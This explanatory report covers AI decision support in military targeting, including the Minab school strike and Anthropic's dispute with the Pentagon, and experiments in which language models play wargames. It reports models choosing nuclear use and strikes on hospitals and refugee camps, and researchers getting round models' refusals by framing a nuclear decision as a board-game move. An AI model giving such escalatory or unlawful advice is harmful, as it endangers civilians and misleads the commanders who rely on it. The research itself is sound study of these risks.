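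Next, the software detects and labels objects. An analyst can compare a label with the image, but is less likely to notice something the software failed to label. Military Times, citing Pentagon data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the outlet that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of all targets because the rest are camouflaged.

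The software then ranks the candidates. Military Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, ranked targets by strategic importance. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role, in which Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Either way, a commander with little time will mostly look at the top of the list. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the recommended one. If the software has already filtered out the alternatives, the commander may not realise there was a choice. In the example, a bridge far down the list might have been a safer way to cut off the missile units.

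The software can also propose how to attack. The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era* cites reporting that Palantir's programs recommend weapons, taking account of stocks and past results, and assess the legal grounds for a strike. The commander can ask for a smaller bomb or a different hour, and a lawyer can reject the legal reasoning. But the lawyer is now checking an assessment instead of making one, and if the choice of target and the legal assessment rely on the same outdated record, both will contain the same mistake.

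After the software recommends a strike, a person approves or rejects it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that is not necessarily the time spent on each, since planners prepare many targets in advance and several teams can work at once. Career concerns can also push officers to approve strikes. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that a commander who overrules the software and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows it can claim to have used the best tool available.

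Finally, the system records the decision. A log of who approved the strike and when would establish formal responsibility. To judge whether the approval was reasonable, investigators would also need to know what was on the screen, how old the data were and which warnings the officer dismissed.

Software also reduces the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. This is much more efficient, but it leaves fewer people who might notice that a record is wrong.

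### The school in Minab

The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International, cited by Military Times, found from satellite images that a wall separated the two by 2016. The *Washington Post*, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site also had separate entrances by then, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had its own website. Anyone who checked recent public information about the site could have seen that the military record was out of date.

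The fullest account of why nobody corrected the error before the Minab school strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to anonymous officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* summarises Bloomberg's finding that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that used to take hours. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no member of those teams reviewed the site.

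CNN's sources put more of the blame on people. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, they said the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". In Bloomberg's account, staff relied on a check that the software did not make. Both accounts could be true. An officer who saw that a record was old would not know from this that the building was now a school, and officers may have seen many such notices. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the war.

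Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Zee News reports that the company also said nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. Former military officials told Semafor that humans were to blame because they had fed stale data into Maven. Nothing made public contradicts Palantir's claim that the software worked as designed, but staff may still have relied on it too much, as the officials in Bloomberg's account allege. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with these functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, so it was evidently possible to build the check that staff had wrongly counted on.

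The Pentagon has released very little. An unnamed official said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026) that it opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Airwars records that by June the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. According to Egypt Independent, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays another explanation from Bloomberg, that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to expect no publication before the elections of 3 November. The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War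 Against Iran?*, a summary of O'Connor's article by the Iranian news agency ABNA.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, as having accomplished nothing for human rights. Although a legal finding of this kind does not depend on knowing what Maven displayed, anyone who wants to prevent a similar mistake needs that information and currently has to rely on anonymous officials for it.

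### Gaza and the effect of volume

Israel's use of similar software in Gaza raised many of these questions earlier. A system called Gospel helps generate targets, mostly buildings and equipment. Another, Lavender, gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. The NZ Herald quotes a former military leader who said that image-recognition software could reduce a week's work to 30 minutes. According to the Herald, an intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets.

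When journalists revealed Lavender in 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, the army's principle is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Early reports claimed that operators spent only seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the crucial human judgement came when commanders chose that level, before Lavender suggested any individual target.

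Faster targeting can increase destruction even if every target is lawful. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) presents an argument that Shereshevsky developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and armies have usually held back from attacking many lawful targets, partly because they could not find or strike them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day. An army that attacks every lawful target could then cause far more harm to civilians without breaking any rule.

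One response he discusses is to presume that a strike is illegal if software helped select the target and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. He acknowledges that this could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

A long target list may also distort strategy. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In July, according to ABNA's summary, the head of Central Command told the Pentagon that American forces had largely run out of listed targets in Iran. The war continued, because the software could help planners find targets but could not predict whether bombing them would make Iran give in.

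### Do people trust the software too much?

Experiments give less support to the fear of blind trust in AI than the debate suggests. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of those rounds.

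Participants' responses to AI advice varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent among those with the least, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Switching was often the right choice, so these figures measure deference more than error. Still, they suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make officers more deferential, and that making them careful requires more thorough training.

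Kahn and colleagues repeated the exercise with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, while the civilians barely distinguished between tested and untested advice.

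The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials suggests that the figure includes trials where the advice matched a participant's first answer, so there was nothing to change.

Another experiment used a replica of a real targeting system and 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of distrust in the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. More detailed information closed the gap. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. A detailed explanation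 could also make people more willing to accept any recommendation, including a bad one.

The Australian Army Research Centre reports that, in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, people did not necessarily give any weight to the software's data.

These results count against the claim that soldiers simply approve whatever a machine suggests, but they don't rule out the failure that officials describe at Minab. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between following bad advice and failing to act because the software raised no alarm, and their experiment could measure only the first. At Minab, some staff apparently took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The participants in the experiment also faced none of the pressures of a real campaign, such as a superior who wants a thousand targets by the next day.

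More accurate software would not necessarily solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its quality varies. Better software could therefore make fewer mistakes while its users became worse at catching those that remained.

### How software could protect civilians

The military case for decision support is that people also make terrible mistakes when they lack it or ignore it. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, errors in the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute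 the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command during the war on Iran, said that AI helped his staff search vast amounts of data in seconds and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Software might also distinguish military from civilian sites more reliably than tired analysts do. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* suggests that if machines take over routine work, people could, in a perfect world, spend more time on harder questions such as whether a strike is lawful. That depends on how commanders use the time they save, and in Iran they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets.

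Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that software will reduce civilian casualties only if armed forces build in tools for that purpose. Palantir's new checks are one example. Another would be a tool that stops an officer from approving a target until someone has compared an old record with a recent image. That comparison would have slowed the first day's strikes, but it could well have revealed the playground in Minab.

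In a 2019 position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged armed forces to use AI to support human decisions instead of replacing them, and to leave people enough time to deliberate even where machines could go faster. It argued that the law places duties on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. On this view, an officer's formal right to reject a recommendation is not enough without a realistic opportunity to examine it.

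### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of Claude through its supply terms. The company was the first leading AI developer to deploy models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in its court petition that it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

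The Pentagon did not accept the two remaining limits. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war on Iran began, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work.

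Neither of Anthropic's limits ruled out Claude's use in Maven, because a model that ranks targets for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon. The company could keep both limits while Claude helped to plan strikes on Iran. The dispute was therefore more about uses that Anthropic feared than about the decision support it was already supplying.

The courts have reached different results because the Pentagon relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under one of them, which defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that this definition did not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith, and that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

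The second law refers to the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled two to one that this wording covers Anthropic, because the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

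Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court. The September ruling still stood then.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because officers need to know that software will work in an operation and that its supplier will not alter it partway through. But the ruling makes it risky for suppliers to build any limit into a model they sell to the military. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Pentagon can also turn to other suppliers. *Trump Admin Admits to Using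 Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government has acknowledged using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, for strikes on Iran. One company's restrictions therefore have little effect unless its competitors adopt them or a law imposes them on all suppliers.

Suppliers of decision-support software could take the less contentious step of telling users exactly what it does not check. Palantir says it was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence, but some officers using Maven apparently believed the system would find them. A plain warning on the approval screen would not have restricted any lawful use and might have prompted someone to look at the school's website.

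## What do experiments show about AI in wargames?

Language models can play through a simulated crisis coherently, and in several experiments some of them threatened or used nuclear weapons. How often they did so depended on the model, the rules of the game and sometimes a single sentence in the instructions. The experiments are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can be unreliable, but much weaker evidence of what a government would do.

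### How a language model takes part

A model can do several jobs in a wargame. In the earlier example, a defence ministry is studying how a neighbour would respond to a naval blockade. A model playing either side receives a description of its country, the events so far and usually a list of possible actions, and replies with a move. As umpire, it reads both sides' moves and describes the consequences, such as a tanker getting through and oil prices falling. It could also write the scenario, with variants in which the neighbour has a powerful ally or an election coming up. After the game, it could search the record for moments when the two sides misread each other.

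Researchers have mostly tested models as players or as advisers to a player, so there is much less evidence on other roles, such as umpire. But an umpire can influence a game as much as any player. If a model acting as umpire exaggerates how angrily the public reacts to a seized ship, both sides may escalate even though each has played cautiously.

Each run of a wargame with an AI model produces a record of the moves, any messages between the players and the model's written reasons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between models, which produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. Analysts can search such a record, unlike a general's thoughts, but the written reasons are not necessarily what caused a move. Payne tried to reduce this problem by making each model write down its assessment and forecast before it chose an action.

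The Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in 2023. The clearest current programme is Thunderforge, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes in a survey of American contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded the contract in March 2025 to a team that includes Anduril, Microsoft and Scale AI. The unit says Thunderforge will draft operational plans and orders and offer "automated wargaming of courses of action". Its first users are the American commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Scale AI has also created Defense Llama, an adapted Meta model, to propose courses of action and analyse adversaries.

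The published experiments use ordinary commercial models or models anyone can download. Drinkall cautions that these results cannot prove how a model adapted for military use would behave, although some of the same tendencies may remain.

### How readily models escalate

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran one of the first large experiments. In each run, a single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, and a second model described the consequences of their actions. The nations had partly conflicting aims and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one that opened with an invasion and one that opened with a cyberattack.

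To measure escalation, the researchers gave every action a weight: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for a neutral act, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. They added up each nation's actions in a turn and averaged the totals across the eight nations. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the game. All five models escalated at the start and none significantly de-escalated later, but most of the increases over a whole game were not statistically significant.

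This average can hide the event that matters most. Suppose that in one turn seven nations each take three de-escalatory actions, for a total of −6 per nation, while the eighth launches a nuclear strike, for 60. The average is (60 − 42) ÷ 8, or 2.25. If all eight nations had only postured once, the average would have been 4, so the turn with the nuclear strike would appear less escalatory.

In the neutral scenario, 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear strikes. The eight nations took about 580 actions per game, so this was an average of 1.2 strikes per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training averaged about 20 per game, and one explanation it generated was, "We have it! Let's use it."

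Payne's study tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, and the games lasted 329 turns in total. In every turn, each model announced a planned action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Neither side could see the other's choice until both had moved.

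In 95 per cent of these games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which target the rival's homeland. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Payne reports it for 14 per cent of GPT-5.2's games and 7 per cent of Gemini's, but each model played only 14 sides (12 against its rivals and two against itself), so these percentages represent two cases and one case. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model had chosen a less extreme nuclear option, which a rule that simulates accidents then raised to all-out war. Gemini therefore made the only deliberate choice of all-out war among the 42 sides that the three models played.

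The rules explain some of this behaviour. The side that escalates further in a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nuclear combat destroys forces on both sides, but civilian deaths do not count towards the result. A player that concedes therefore loses territory and gains nothing in return, so a model that never concedes may be responding to the game's incentives.

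GPT-5.2's response to deadlines is harder to dismiss. In games without a deadline, it stayed restrained and lost all four of its games against the other two models. In games with one, it won six out of eight, and the median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000. A player about to lose for good has an obvious reason to gamble, and Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

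### Comparison with human experts

High rates of escalation are hard to interpret without knowing what people would do in the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams to advise an American president during a confrontation with Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, a new AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams discussing the same crisis, with 80 games for each version of the set-up.

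GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 available actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, was therefore the least like the experts. These figures may overstate the similarity, because "about as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and a comparison with 48 teams can miss moderate differences.

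This study's results are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless the other side fired first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to use the AI-enabled weapon to select targets. The models chose less aggressive actions when the researchers asked for a team's decision directly, without simulating a discussion first.

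The models were worst at representing different kinds of people. The researchers described some teams as made up entirely of strict pacifists and others entirely of aggressive sociopaths, but found no significant difference in what the teams did. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion, a pattern the researchers call a "farcical harmony". A ministry that wanted to compare how a cautious and a reckless cabinet would respond to its blockade might therefore have found no difference between them.

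Orders also sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect on the models. The president's instructions were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and, as the lowest priority, avoid escalation with China. Adding these instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, possibly because it gave more weight to protecting the ships than to avoiding escalation.

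This problem predates language models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, when the American military tried replacing human wargame players with computer models decades ago, play became more "rational" but led to more use of nuclear weapons. One explanation, which Rivera and colleagues also cite, is that such programs leave out the harms of war that are hard to quantify.

### Strikes on civilians

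A model can also give unlawful advice without escalating to nuclear weapons. Drinkall tested this by adapting Rivera and colleagues' published code. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 runs of an air war, controlling six nations for 14 turns. The war was set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps.

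Llama struck at least one purely civilian target in two-thirds of its runs, with an average of 3.47 such strikes per run. GPT-4o did so in about a third of its runs, with an average of 1.50, and Gemini in a sixth, with an average of 0.90. The region made little difference. Only people can break humanitarian law, so Drinkall treats the strikes as recommendations that would probably be unlawful if a commander approved them.

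Six nations that each take three actions a turn make 252 choices in 14 turns. If they chose at random from the list, they would hit a purely civilian target 42 times on average, so all three models avoided most such strikes, and Gemini avoided nearly all of them. But a planning officer would still face an occasional proposal to bomb a hospital among hundreds of acceptable ones, and automation bias makes such rare errors easy to miss.

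The strikes also became more harmful as the game went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the civilian deaths that each type of strike would cause. Across strikes on civilian and mixed-use targets, the average expected death toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision per model would not have shown this increase.

Drinkall acknowledges that a list with so many strikes may have encouraged violence, and that the study has no human players for comparison. The differences between models are more informative than the totals because all three had the same list. Llama was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to strike at least one civilian target in a run, but no difference between those two was statistically significant.

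### When the question changes

Full games take a long time to run and are hard to compare, so some researchers ask models single multiple-choice questions instead. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, built from 400 scenarios by putting different countries into the same situations. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models often gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United Kingdom and the United States.

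*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested eight newer models on nuclear policy. The team wrote 151 scenarios and asked each model every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

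The pattern between countries in the 2025 study did not carry over. The models chose nuclear options least often when advising the United States, in 10 per cent of answers, and most often when advising North Korea, in 31 per cent. This is not strictly a failed replication, because the models were newer and the measure covered only nuclear options. Some of the differences between countries may also be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines. But a planner who relied on the 2025 study to predict more caution when the models advised America's rivals would have been wrong.

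The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated under the same conditions. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary. A stricter setting would probably reduce the disagreement, but it would not make the advice sounder. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

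The language a model reasons in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country on the last move of a game. The country had already armed its nuclear weapons, its opponent had none, and a launch would win at once with no retaliation. The instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. When the country was already far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

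Touchent then kept the English prompt and added an instruction to write all reasoning in a particular language. The launch rate, originally 40 per cent, rose to 93 per cent when the model was told to reason in English and was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. A poor translation of the scenario cannot explain the gap between the two languages, because the scenario stayed in English. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts associate nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check.

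GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear-armed state through a whole crisis | Reached at least tactical use on 64 per cent of the sides it played; never chose all-out war |
| Jensen and colleagues, nuclear benchmark | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Under 2 per cent of answers |
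| Touchent | Choose the last move of a game that a launch would win without retaliation | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

None of these figures measures a general willingness to use nuclear weapons, though each could support a headline about how dangerous or restrained the model is. The model's willingness depends on the situation, as a person's presumably would. A good adviser should respond to a deadline or to an opponent that cannot retaliate, because these are real differences between crises. Changing the language of the reasoning or repeating a question doesn't change the crisis, so different answers in those cases are better evidence that the model is unreliable.

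The effect of framing varies between studies. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear options for three of eight models, by at most 8 percentage points. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports larger and more uniform effects in a simulated dispute over Greenland. Language about coercion made all eight models more escalatory, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, while language about law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. A staff officer briefing a model could therefore influence its advice unintentionally, and two departments that describe the same crisis differently could get opposite recommendations.

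### Old models and imaginary stakes

Developers have since replaced every model in the two studies from 2024 and released successors to those in Payne's, so it would be wrong to quote GPT-3.5's nuclear strikes as a description of current systems. But newer models are not reliably more restrained, and the choice of model can matter as much as its age. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English unless its side was losing, while GPT-5.2 launched every time.

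A defence ministry would therefore have to test the exact system it plans to use, with its own instructions and documents, and repeat the tests after each update. Such tests could find dangerous behaviour but not rule it out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation in military use.

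Another objection is that nothing is at stake for a model in a game. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly. The launch rates therefore come from models that had reason to think no one would die. But this cannot fully explain escalation, because some models also launched nuclear strikes when Rivera and colleagues told them their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

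Human players also know that they are in a game, and their wargames do not predict wars either, so it would be unfair to reject AI wargames for failing to do so. A real crisis happens once, under conditions that no game reproduced exactly, so there is rarely a fair way to score a forecast. For nuclear war between great powers, there is no case to compare with.

Armed forces play wargames more to train officers and learn from them than to predict events. Officers practise making decisions under pressure and find out where their plans are weak. They also bring knowledge that may not be in any document, such as how long a ministry takes to approve an order or which ally's promises its diplomats doubt. When they disagree, the organisers learn something about how a real cabinet might split. A game between two models gives officers no practice, and the simulated teams that Lamparth and colleagues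 studied hardly disagreed.

### What thousands of runs can add

The best argument for AI wargames is that people can play only a few games. Gathering 214 experts is expensive, and Lamparth and colleagues still had only 48 teams to divide among several versions of one crisis. They accept that language models could reduce the cost and the long gaps between games, and let states test many more scenarios, methods of deterrence and ways to avoid accidental escalation. Payne similarly argues that models can play thousands of games, which would let researchers examine how stable a deterrence arrangement is without waiting for a crisis.

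More runs give a more precise measurement of a model under one set of instructions, but a planner still wouldn't know which instructions best resemble the crisis. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet launched in 12 of 30 English runs, or 40 per cent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 58 per cent. If 3,000 runs had produced the same 40 per cent, the range would shrink to roughly 38 to 42 per cent. Yet adding one sentence about the language of reasoning raised the rate to 93 per cent, far outside either range.

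Some of the extra runs should therefore vary the set-up. A ministry could reword the briefing, swap the countries, change the order of the options and use models from different developers. If the neighbour gives way in nearly all of these versions, the finding does not depend on one particular wording. The models may still all share a mistake, since they learn from many of the same books and articles. For instance, Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations have written more about how crises escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may have absorbed this imbalance.

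Another claimed benefit of AI is a wider range of options, though the evidence is modest. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of their nuclear questions with "None of the above" added and invited the models to propose something else. The models did so in 40 of 136 answers. Most of the proposals combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. At least one of the two reviewers could match 28 of the 40 to the answer the same model usually gave. Such proposals could still help a planning team, because a workable condition may make an agreement possible, but they are not evidence that the models were finding strategies experts had overlooked.

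*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends using such experiments to generate hypotheses and test theoretical intuitions, as a supplement to historical research and studies of people. The ministry with the blockade could run 5,000 games between models before inviting any officers. If 40 of them ended in war after a collision between two coastguard ships, a danger nobody in the ministry had considered, it would have good reason to ask experienced officers and diplomats to play the collision themselves, and to check whether the two coastguards can contact each other. The result would not mean that the real chance of such a war is 0.8 per cent.

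## Would the agreed principles govern an AI wargame?

Most of the texts that states have agreed on military AI would apply to an AI wargame once its results help a minister decide something. They offer little guidance on how to run the game or when to trust it, and the three REAIM documents never use the word "wargame". A government would have a lot to do if it wanted to follow the texts, but it could try to avoid them by calling the game training or research. The hypothetical case below shows how much their application depends on a few words.

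### A border crisis, played 1,000 times

Border guards have exchanged fire in a disputed valley, and the neighbouring state has sent two brigades towards it. The defence minister must advise the cabinet within a week. Planning staff draft four responses: wait, reinforce the border while offering talks, call up reserves, or seize the valley's two bridges before the neighbour's troops arrive. One language model plays the home government, another the neighbour, and a third acts as umpire. The staff run each option 250 times and count a run as a win if the home side holds the valley after ten turns.

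Seizing the bridges wins 155 of its 250 games, or 62 per cent. Reinforcing and talking wins 130, or 52 per cent. If the two options were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 40 attempts. The staff therefore send the minister a single page, which recommends seizing the bridges because that option "won most often in 1,000 simulations".

The page leaves out that 20 of the games that began at the bridges ended in general war, compared with two of those that began with talks. It also does not mention that a model chose all of the neighbour's moves.

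### The three REAIM documents

The REAIM documents contain few of the words that an official would look for.

| Term | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Simulation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Exercise | Absent | One of the measures for responsible AI that states will discuss | "Table-top exercises" to build trust between states |
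| Planning | Absent | Absent | Only the planning of an AI system itself |
| Decision support | Absent, but AI can "shape and impact decision making" | Systems "for combat operations" | Systems that should support human judgement |

The nearest thing to a wargame in any of the three is a table-top exercise, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis. It appears alongside seminars and workshops as something for states to do together, not as a use of AI to regulate. Persi Paoli and colleagues list "training and simulation" separately from command and control among the activities that benefit from AI. That division suits a game that officers play to learn, but the ministry's game starts as simulation and ends as advice to a decision-maker. Officials who classify it as training could therefore overlook the principles on decisions.

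The REAIM Call to Action applies because it mentions decision-making, and a game that produces a recommendation shapes a decision. Under its wording, endorsers work to keep humans accountable for such decisions and to make sure that personnel understand a system's limitations. The ministry could meet the first commitment by having the minister sign the order, which the minister would have done anyway. The second would require the planning staff to know, for example, that a model may give different advice when they reword the briefing.

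The Blueprint for Action, which REAIM (2024) published after the Seoul summit, is more specific. States agreed that decision-support systems "for combat operations" could deserve particular attention. Seizing two bridges is a combat operation, but the minister is still deciding whether to start one, and the other three options involve no immediate combat. An official could argue that the phrase does not cover the wargame because the two armies are not yet fighting, though a cautious one would apply it anyway. The rest of the document would still apply, because its principles cover all "AI applications in the military domain", which Carnegie Council (2024) takes to include decision-making.

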